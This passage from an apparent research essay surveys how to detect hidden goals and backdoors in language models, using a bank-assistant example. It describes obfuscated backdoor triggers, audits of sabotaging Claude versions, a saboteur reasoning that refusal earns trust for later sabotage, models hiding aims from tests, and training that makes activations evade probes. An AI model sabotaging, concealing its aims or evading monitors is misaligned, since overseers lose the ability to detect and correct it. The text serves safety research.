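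With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if the attacker altered a small enough share of inputs. The defender trains several new functions, each on a small sample of the suspect function's answers, and has them vote on the given input. If the attacker altered one input in a million and each sample has 1,000 inputs, 99.9% of samples contain no altered input. The vote therefore shows what the original function would have answered, and a different answer from the suspect function reveals the backdoor.

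A defender with realistic computing power can lose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble, or *obfuscate*, the altered function so thoroughly that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Haralambiev's argument depends on this kind of result, but it requires an attacker who scrambles the function deliberately. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors built with obfuscation as still far from practical. A looser kind of obfuscation is more plausible, because researchers still understand little of what happens inside most trained networks.

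Christiano and colleagues also show that a function can be hard to learn and still easy to defend. In one example, they take a class of essentially random functions, each with one input treated as a special case. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently from examples, but a defender can read its description and check whether a given input is the special case. Haralambiev argues that nobody can detect the trigger because nobody can learn it, and this example shows that the inference is not valid in general.

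Decision trees give a more natural example. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and a random input has about a one in a million chance of reaching a given answer 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to use an answer about that deep, so the defender only has to count the questions to detect it. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence *mechanistic* because it is based on how the function reached its answer. They hope for something similar in neural networks, such as a detector for the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, but they have few examples so far.

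In practice, the defender may also know more than the game allows. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center, points out that a developer can watch the whole training process. A defender who has the attacker's secret key can easily detect even the scrambled backdoor, and a record of training might help in a similar way.

### Could ordinary training produce such a trigger?

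Haralambiev suggests that a detector of lies could find a goal the model sincerely holds. On this view, training that rewards coherent justifications pushes models towards triggers so complex that they are almost pseudorandom. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt this.

If a developer or an attacker teaches a model a trigger through labelled examples, and the model then responds correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the trigger's rule from those examples. Anyone else with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. This kind of training therefore can't teach a model a rule that is too complex for any efficient procedure to learn. The same holds for training on people's preferences between answers, if the trigger enters only through those preferences.

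Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule was that the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule was that the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 trigger examples, the models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender trained on equally many examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. On the hard rule, both the models and the defender scored within two percentage points of 50%, the accuracy of guessing. The models had partly memorised their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but could not apply the rule to new ones.

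This counts against the idea that models drift towards pseudorandom triggers, but it doesn't refute it. Kaneko's proof is about a rule that somebody is trying to teach, so it doesn't exclude a complicated trigger that arose as a side effect of training. The defender in the proof also needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a developer who doesn't suspect a hidden goal has none.

### What has to accompany a lie detector

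The theory therefore doesn't rule out detecting sincere goals, but a lie detector can't do it alone. It needs a second method that detects either the goal's effects or its content.

A goal's effects on behavior are the easier place to start, because a model that sees nothing wrong with its goal has less reason to hide what it does. A few questions about dieting would expose Haralambiev's Fanatic, whatever the probe's result. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test at Anthropic. The team audited five versions of a Claude model: three that sabotaged the company's work but had not been trained to conceal it, and two that were harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit round, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five models. The auditor put the chance of sabotage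 above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two.

Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations diluted that evidence, much as averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. The human auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues caution that subtler sabotage, or a model that recognises a test, would be harder to catch.

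One of their conversations shows that effects do not always reveal a model's aim. An employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission, and it rightly refused. Its aim showed only in the content of its written reasoning, where it had considered that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later.

Methods for reading a goal's content from activations are much less developed. The probe that located the goal square in a grid worked with a goal stated in the prompt, and tools that describe activations in words may only be repeating the prompt. The bank can start by measuring the goal's effects on the assistant's advice. It can invent customers who would do better with a rival's loan and count how often the assistant tells them so. This test would expose an assistant that sincerely believes the bank's loans are better as readily as one that lies about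 them.

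## Should the verdict survive changes to the model?

The bank's tests apply to one version of its assistant. Within weeks, the developer may replace that version with a new release or with a compressed version of the same model that costs less to run. If the assistant keeps its aim, the detector's verdict should stay the same. But a probe reads lists of numbers, and these can change completely even if the aim doesn't.

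### The same computation with different numbers

Suppose a probe has weights w = (1, 0) and no constant term, and the model's activations are (3, 1), so the score is 3. Rotating the model's internal coordinates by a quarter turn changes every pair (x, y) into (−y, x), so the activations become (−1, 3). If the weights of the next layer rotate in the same way, the model's output doesn't change, but the old probe now gives a score of −1. The probe has to change to keep the verdict constant, and rotating its weights as well, to (0, 1), restores the score of 3.

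Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove how far this freedom goes in a network's final layer. If two models have final layers of equal width and give every possible next token the same score on every input, then under mild conditions their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch, and possibly a constant shift. If the map is A, the probe's weights have to change from w to (A⁻¹)ᵀw. A rotation therefore rotates the weights too, while a stretch requires the opposite change, so if the first activation doubles, giving (6, 1), its weight must fall from 1 to 0.5. The exact result doesn't cover the middle layers, which many probes read.

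Models that different companies train separately need not share coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that probes moved unchanged from one to the other did no better than guessing.

Bakker and Louizos then replaced the raw activations with angles. They chose several hundred example texts, called anchors, and described each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. In the example above, an anchor at (1, 0) is about 18° from (3, 1). After the quarter turn, the anchor is at (0, 1) and the text at (−1, 3), and the angle is still about 18°. A stretch would change the angle. Probes trained on these angles in one model and tested in another kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUROC's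 margin above chance.

The method can fail even when the model contains the relevant information. A probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787.

### Which updates make a probe worse

An updated model usually starts from its predecessor's weights, so its coordinates should be closer to the old ones. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how close they stay. Duan trained probes on two models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse, then kept the probes fixed while the models went through twelve kinds of update.

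Some of the updates were *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Others were *fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on a small set of examples. Duan used LoRA, a low-compute method that learns a small correction to the weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
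|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

This makes sense, because quantisation is meant to preserve the model's output and fine-tuning is meant to change it. The damage also depended on the target. Across all updates, 57% of the tests on personal information showed a fall of 0.05 or more, compared with 8% of the tests on requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may partly explain the higher figure. But fine-tuning on refusals did little harm to the probe for requests the model should refuse, so training a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

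The information usually survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage even though the models had changed much more. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them to both the developer's chat version of each model and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on XSTest, a benchmark of requests that only sound dangerous and their unsafe counterparts.

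If the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, and the two classes formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. For the models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, that predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. The angle was therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

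Duan's and Tsatsos's results are hard to reconcile. Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest, so the choice of data may explain part of the difference. But Bakker and Louizos found that ordinary probes trained on XSTest lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC after brief fine-tuning on refusals. Where the probes read the model's activations may matter more. Duan read the last token at six preset layers, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and picked the layer that worked best on the training data. No one has tested whether this explains the different results.

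Probes do seem to transfer better between models with shared ancestry. Tsatsos notes that Anthropic's defection probes transferred between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents came from the same base model, but not between base models. Such transfer is only partly useful in a goal detector, because a probe that keeps working when the hidden goal changes can't show that the goal has changed.

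### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Like translation, a model update can leave a probe's ranking intact but make its old threshold wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes for harmful requests to flag 1% of harmless ones, then updated the models without changing the probes or thresholds.

In the worst of 18 cases, replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the assistant version raised the false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In another case the scores moved the other way, and the share of harmful requests the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would not have flagged any of them.

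A small shift is enough to cause this. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, harmful and harmless, the ranking stays the same. But the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so it flags 15% of harmless requests. In the real data, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the change in false alarms.

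The kind of update mattered here too. In separate experiments on one model, fine-tuning on safety data shifted the false-alarm rate at least five times as much as fine-tuning on general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale. The paper's explanation is that safety training moves harmless requests towards the side the probe classifies as harmful.

### Do rounding and hardware change the verdict?

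A model's numbers can change even when nobody updates it. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can depend on how many requests the system processes together, which has nothing to do with any one customer.

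Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the batch size and numerical precision for three models, using probes for spam and for the sentiment of film reviews. The changes altered 0.076% of verdicts (about one in 1,300) for probes that read the end of the prompt, and 2.8% for probes that read the 20th token of the model's reply.

Most of that increase came from differences in the generated text. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then differs. At the 20th token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the replies had diverged, but only 0.15% where they had matched. With 32-bit precision, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

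The sentiment of a review doesn't depend on the batch size, so whenever two runs disagreed, one verdict was wrong. Most of this didn't show up in overall accuracy, which moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points at the 20th token, because the changes went in both directions about equally often. A check for this fault should therefore compare verdicts case by case. Safety probes may be more fragile than these, since their cases are harder and often lie closer to the threshold.

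Khatri ran some models on different processors at different precisions, so he could not isolate the effect of hardware. Shire and Kim ran one model with identical weights on two types of processor. The activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value at every layer. So for detectors that read the prompt, rounding and hardware are minor problems compared with fine-tuning.

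### Repairing an old probe

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless requests through each updated model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them reached. This required no new labels, and in all nine cases they tested, it brought false alarms back to within a few per cent of the target. It did not always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 71.3% of harmful requests before the update and 62.6% after it with the new threshold. The stored requests also need protection, because someone who can tamper with them can disable the detector.

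In *Realignment*, the designer runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a map A that brings the new activations h′ close to the old ones. The designer then applies the old probe to Ah′ instead of h′. In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half of the lost AUROC, but typical results were much better. The probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations.

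Realigning a probe does not reliably fix a bad threshold. When Shire and Kim tried it in 27 cases, the AUROC stayed high, but the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. A designer who realigns a probe should therefore measure its false-alarm rate again.

In Bakker and Louizos's tests, the probes that read angles to anchors lost between 0.1 and 4.2 points of AUROC after fine-tuning, compared with 4.8 to 9.8 for ordinary probes. This advantage doesn't seem to come from the fact that rotation preserves angles. If it did, recomputing the anchors with the updated model should have helped, since anchors and texts would then rotate together, but it brought no consistent improvement. The angle probes also combined six layers, while each ordinary probe read one, which may explain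 some of the advantage.

### When the update changes the goal

All these repairs assume that the old verdicts are still right. This is true for the probes from Duan and from Shire and Kim, because their labels describe the prompt, and a request for help with a bomb is harmful whichever model receives it. But an update can change a model's goals, so the success of realignment on harmful requests is no evidence that it is safe for a goal detector.

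Suppose the probe reads two of the bank's assistant's activations, and the second is 1 if the assistant aims to sell the bank's loan and 0 if it doesn't. The probe has weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5. Before an update, three customers' questions produce activations of (3, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the probe flags none of them. The update gives the assistant the sales aim. The same questions now produce (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the old probe correctly flags all three.

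If the bank assumes this is ageing and realigns the probe, it looks for a linear map from the new activations to the old ones. The only map that fits keeps the first activation and multiplies the second by 0, which returns every score to 0 and erases the evidence of the new aim. If only rotations were allowed, the best-fitting one would give scores of about −0.26, 0.13 and 0.53, so the probe would still miss the aim with two of the three customers. Resetting the threshold is just as dangerous, because the bank would set it so that the updated assistant's ordinary sessions pass.

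A stable score also does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is unchanged. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which a probe could still detect harmful requests after a model was compressed, but this did not show that the model still refused them.

### Telling a moved representation from a changed goal

To separate the two, the bank needs versions of the *updated* model whose aims it knows. None of these studies tests such a procedure on goals, so what follows is inference. The bank could make two copies of the updated assistant and train one to serve the customer and the other to sell the bank's loan. It would then run the old probe on both copies and on the updated assistant. Suppose that before the update, the assistant and a copy with the customer aim both scored 0, and a copy with the sales aim scored 1. The table shows some possible scores after the update.

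| Updated assistant | Copy with customer aim | Copy with sales aim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | The representation moved and the aim stayed the same |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The assistant acquired the sales aim |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | The assistant acquired the sales aim, and a shift in the scores hides it |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The old probe no longer detects the aim |

Only the first result justifies a repair that restores the old verdict. After the last result, the bank would have to train a new probe on the two copies and apply it to the assistant. Anyone who checked only whether the assistant's score had changed would miss the third result.

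The copies are the weak point, because training them also shifts their activations, as Duan's results on fine-tuning show, and a planted aim may look different inside the model from one that arose by itself. Setting the aims with system prompts would avoid the extra training, but an aim stated in the prompt is easier to detect than a hidden one.

The bank should therefore also collect evidence that doesn't depend on activations. It can give the old and new assistants the same invented customers, who would all do better with a rival's loan, and compare the advice. If the new assistant starts recommending the bank's loan, a change of coordinates can't explain this, but a change in what the assistant knows about loans could. Unchanged advice is weaker evidence that the aim is the same, since an assistant with a new aim might recognise the test and hide it.

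The customers should be new and should cover each kind of aim that worries the bank. An experiment by Shire and Kim supports this. A deliberate update could weaken detection of one category of harm without triggering two general checks, but held-out labelled examples of that category revealed the change. The researchers designed this test after seeing the problem, and it can detect weakening only in the categories it includes. The bank also has to run its tests before it repairs the probe, while the old scores can still show that something has changed.

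## What happens when a model is trained against its detector?

Suppose the bank's probe flags the assistant, and the developer trains the assistant until the probe stops flagging it. This is an example of *optimisation pressure*, which is training or selection that rewards a model for a low score on a detector. The training can lower the score by removing the sales aim, or by changing only the activations that the probe reads and leaving the aim in place. The bank can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

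The probe that learned mainly from tone shows why training against a detector makes the features it neglects dangerous. It scored the pushy assistant with the sales aim at 0.99. Removing the aim but keeping the pushiness lowers the score only to 0.98, while making the assistant polite and keeping the aim lowers it to 0.02. Training the assistant to reduce this score would therefore make it polite without removing the sales aim. Before such training, the probe's weakness mattered only if a polite assistant with the sales aim happened to appear, which may have been rare. Training makes that case likely because it favors low scores. The same applies to directions that a probe ignores entirely.

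In experiments, researchers have produced *obfuscated activations* against several kinds of monitor. A monitor scores these activations as harmless even though what it looks for is present. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) notes that some kinds of monitor were more susceptible than others. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with lie detectors produced honesty in some conditions and evasion in others.

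Hudson (2025), in *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals*, points out that when a monitor misses an unwanted behaviour, training can reward that behaviour, and nobody fixes the mistake because nobody knows about it. Hudson proposes letting the model override its monitor without penalty and rewarding each action as if the model had done so, which would remove the benefit of tricking the monitor. He argues for this conceptually and has not tested it.

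Using a detector to choose between finished models creates much less pressure to evade it than training against it does. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an example by Matt MacDermott. Suppose 90 of 100 models are misaligned, and a test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the misaligned ones. Nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and the test is easy to evade, nearly all of them pass and the chance stays at about 10%. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training after each failed test is gradually training against the test.

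### Using a probe to make a model less toxic

Wehner and Fritz tested whether a probe can be used to improve a model and still work afterwards. They chose toxic language, which is easy to check in the replies. Their model, Gemma-3-1B, had not been trained as an assistant, and 23% of its replies to hostile online comments were toxic.

The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. A scorer picked the least and most toxic replies, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. They used three scorers: a classifier that reads text, a linear probe on the model's activations, and the average of ten such probes. After training, they retested the probes, along with two probes they had kept out of training and two they fitted to the trained model.

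| Scorer | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes reduced toxic replies by more than a third, and newly fitted probes could still find toxicity. The text classifier seems to have done slightly better, but Wehner and Fritz also used it to measure the results, which favours it. Each percentage comes from 100 replies, so the difference between 11% and 15% is only four replies.

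Surprisingly, probes worked worst on the model trained without one. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer the replies a probe picked encourages a model to keep the features that the probe reads. But the model received only pairs of texts, never the probe's scores, so any such effect must be indirect. Another possible explanation is that the text classifier supplied the labels for testing the probes. Training with it may have removed the replies it rated most clearly toxic, leaving borderline cases that are harder for any probe to classify. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and call their results noisy, so chance could also partly explain the ranking.

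In another experiment, they trained the model on the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might do with unfiltered text from social media, and added a penalty whenever a fixed probe gave the model's activations a high score. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, so the penalty helped little. Here the training did act directly on the activations. Afterward, the probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for probes on the model trained without a penalty. The model may have partly evaded that probe, but new probes on the same model could still detect toxicity about as well, with an AUROC of 0.973.

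Using ten probes instead of one didn't make the model less toxic in either experiment. It raised the AUROC of the held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994 when the probes were used to choose between replies, but there was no such gain when they were used as a penalty. The ten probes did differ, with directions about 75° apart on average. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if the developer can fit new probes afterwards. That is true of the models trained with probes, but new probes reached an AUROC of only 0.770 on the model trained with the text classifier.

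The experiment does not show whether the trained model stopped forming toxic replies internally or still forms them but writes something cleaner. The difference hardly matters to someone reading the reply, but it is central to detecting a hidden goal, which a model could keep while its output looks clean.

### Relying on probes more heavily

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only signal for teaching models to be harmless or honest. At each step the model wrote answers, the probes scored its activations, and training pushed the scores down. A penalty kept its answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

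When the probes stayed fixed during training, their scores reached the target but the models kept giving harmful answers. Harmful answers became much rarer when the researchers updated the probes after every step, using the same labelled examples. In the honesty experiment, updated probes raised a model's score on a test of lying under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

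The harmless models weren't good assistants, though. They openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled. Penalising the activations of bad answers had steered the models away from those answers without teaching them how to give good ones. The models in the honesty experiment didn't have this problem, and their answers stayed coherent.

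Probes fitted after training worked almost as well as those fitted to the original models. Their AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and between 0.98 and 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. These results are less reassuring for goal detection than they look, because the main test used answers from existing data sets. It measured whether the trained model still represents harm or dishonesty in text it reads, which a model would do whether it had good aims or had learned to conceal bad ones.

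Another approach is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model instead of on the model being trained. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this in *Features as Rewards* to train Gemma-3-12B to make fewer false factual claims. When one probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes graded the retraction or correction. The grading probes used the frozen copy's activations as it read the text, so changes in the trained model's own activations couldn't affect the grade. The model could still raise its grade by writing text that the grading probes misjudged.

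False claims fell by 58% in the complete system, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which also made the text that followed more accurate. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't just become vaguer. The grading probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. Prasad and colleagues infer that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, and they warn that further training might change this.

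Hollinsworth and colleagues separate the detector from the model even further. Their lie detector only decides which replies a trusted reviewer checks, and the model trains on preferences derived from the resulting labels. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is far more than one would expect from a detector that misses 1% of lies. Either training favoured the lies the detector misses, or the detector works less well on the model's own replies than on the prewritten ones it was trained on.

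### Should monitors stay out of training?

Many safety researchers think developers should never train on tools that read a model's thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and in 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes both. Mowshowitz argues that developers need these tools to find out when a model misbehaves, and that training on them ruins the tools just when they matter most.

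Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for studying the use of model internals in training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He writes that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but not on activations. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. And training tends to find the easiest solution, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the wanted behaviour is to learn.

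Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to have a *held-out detector*, one that training never uses. A developer who trains only on outputs can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. If the developer trains on the activations too and then stops seeing bad behaviour, the model may just have learned to obfuscate its activations. Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise.

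Nanda answered that there are many possible tools for examining a model's internals. If linear probes stop working, more complex probes or models that describe activations in words may still work. He also doubts that auditors have much to lose yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. The toxicity and harmlessness experiments give his answer some support, since new probes worked after training. But the experiments used small models and brief training runs, and the researchers had labelled examples of what they were looking for. Schoen's objection is about the case where nobody has such examples.

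Nanda worries more about probes that developers refit throughout training than about fixed ones, because refitting puts pressure on the model to become unreadable by any probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that refitting made the training work and that the models mostly stayed readable. But some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted the probes from scratch after each step, and training for harmlessness lasted only 50 steps, so his worry about longer training remains open.

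*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that developers should train on some varied measures of good behaviour and keep others for evaluation. When a monitor catches misbehaviour, they should teach the principle behind the right behaviour, because just penalising what was caught is more likely to teach concealment. The essay also suggests that with enough variety it might be safe to train on every available measure. Commenters object that without a held-out test nobody could tell whether this had worked, and that objection seems right.

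Even strict separation doesn't guarantee that a monitor keeps working, and this is clearest for written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that monitorability may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

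Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, without using a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe a training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Keeping an independent check

The bank should keep at least one detector that its developer never uses in training. In MacDermott's example, nine aligned and nine misaligned models passed the test. If a held-out test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about eight of the aligned models and one of the misaligned ones pass it too, so the chance that a model passing both is aligned rises to 90%. If the two tests make the same errors, the chance stays at 50%. A second linear probe trained on the same pushy assistants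 would probably share the first one's weakness, so the held-out detector needs different training data and preferably a different method. The bank should also use the held-out detector sparingly, because if the developer retrains the assistant every time this detector flags it, the detector comes under optimisation pressure too.

After the training, the bank can fit a new probe and compare it with the old one. For toxicity this was easy, because the trained model still wrote some toxic replies that could be used to fit the new probe. To fit one for a goal, the bank would again need copies of the trained assistant with known aims. It should also test the assistant's advice on invented customers who would do better with a rival's loan. If the old probe no longer flags the assistant, the new probe and the advice test help to explain why.

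| New probe | Advice to invented customers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the assistant | Favours the bank | The aim remains, and the old probe no longer detects it |
| Flags the assistant | Favours the customer | The assistant is hiding the aim, or the new probe is wrong |
| Does not flag it | Favours the bank | Both probes miss the aim, or the bad advice has another cause |
| Does not flag it | Favours the customer | The training probably removed the aim |

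The bank should invent these customers after training ends and keep them secret from the developer. If the developer had trained the assistant on them, good advice to them would be little evidence of how it advises anyone else.

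## How can the right invariances be specified, trained and tested?

The bank has to decide in advance which changes should affect its detectors' verdicts, including those of any detectors it holds out of training. That depends on the decision the verdicts will inform. Suppose the bank won't release the assistant if the assistant puts the bank's income above the customer's interests. The detector then has to distinguish an assistant that looks for the customer's best loan from one that pushes either the bank's own loan or the most expensive one, but it doesn't have to distinguish between the two harmful aims.

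Next, the bank lists the changes it expects and sorts them into those that must not affect the verdict and those that must change it. Some changes will fit neither list. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, where they studied language models' answers using about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. They classed a pair as *invariant* if both prompts should get the same response, *dependent* if a good response needs the demographic information, and *agnostic* if either would be acceptable.

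Anyone who labelled a pair "dependent" had to name the content that should differ. The bank could adopt a similar rule, so that whoever wants a change to move the verdict has to name the difference in the goal. Demir and colleagues admit that their labels rest on contestable value judgments, and the same is true of some rows in the bank's list:

| Change | Required response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
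| Typo in the customer's message | Stay | Spelling has no bearing on the assistant's aim |
| Many pages of account statements added | Stay | The aim is the same for long and short messages |
| Pushy tone replaced by a polite one | Stay | Either aim can come with either tone |
| Question translated | Stay, if the aim is the same in both languages | Some goals depend on language, as in the model organism that failed maths questions in English |
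| "Not" added to the instruction to mention cheaper loans | Move | The assistant now conceals better offers |
| "Customer" replaced by "bank" as the beneficiary | Move | The assistant now works for someone else |
| "Unless the customer might leave" added to a duty to explain fees | Move | The aim differs for exactly the customers it could harm |
| Harmful aim held sincerely instead of concealed | Stay | Customers get the same bad advice |
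| Model updated | Stay if the aim survived, move if it changed | The activations can shift in both cases |
| Private customer replaced by a business customer | Disputed | A live monitor should follow the aim in each conversation, while an audit should give one verdict on the whole model |
| Assistant asked to play a character | Disputed | The default-assistant, active-persona and any-context standards disagree |

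The row on sincere aims rules out relying only on a lie detector, such as the probe that Haralambiev tested.

The three instruction rows apply only to instructions from the bank. If a customer pastes in an email that contains the words "do not mention cheaper loans", neither the assistant's aim nor the detector's verdict should change. The same edit can therefore belong to either list, depending on who wrote the sentence.

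The bank should settle the disputed rows before testing, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the standard its detector meets. If it can't settle a row, it can report that row's results separately and leave its pairs out of training. Demir and colleagues trained for invariance only on the pairs they had labelled invariant, which preserved the quality of answers where the demographic information mattered.

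### Building the pairs

Programmers have long tested software by changing an input and checking that the output responds as it should. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this practice to language software with a method called CheckList. An *invariance test* makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about a flight. A *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame." The tester works through a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling names, typos and negation, and whose columns are types of test.

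These tests can use unlabelled text because they compare two outputs with each other. In Google's commercial sentiment-rating service, swapping locations changed the prediction in 20.8% of cases, and adding a negative phrase made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6%. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people without it.

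The bank's different-goal pairs should have a stricter pass criterion than the test with the negative phrase, though. That test fails only if the rating rises, so a program that gives every text the same rating passes it, along with every invariance test. A pair should count as passed only if the detector both flags the harmful goal and clears the harmless one.

Someone also has to write the edits. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to examples from ten existing test sets. The changes usually altered the correct answer, such as replacing "two dogs" with "three dogs" in the description of a photo. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples, although the experts did not design the edits to fool them. One person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week.

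Gardner and colleagues advise using a program to write paraphrases and having experts write the edits that change the answer. A program that could reliably make those edits would usually need to be able to do the task already. Gardner and colleagues also advise writing the edits without looking at any model's output, since the test set would otherwise be tailored to that model's quirks.

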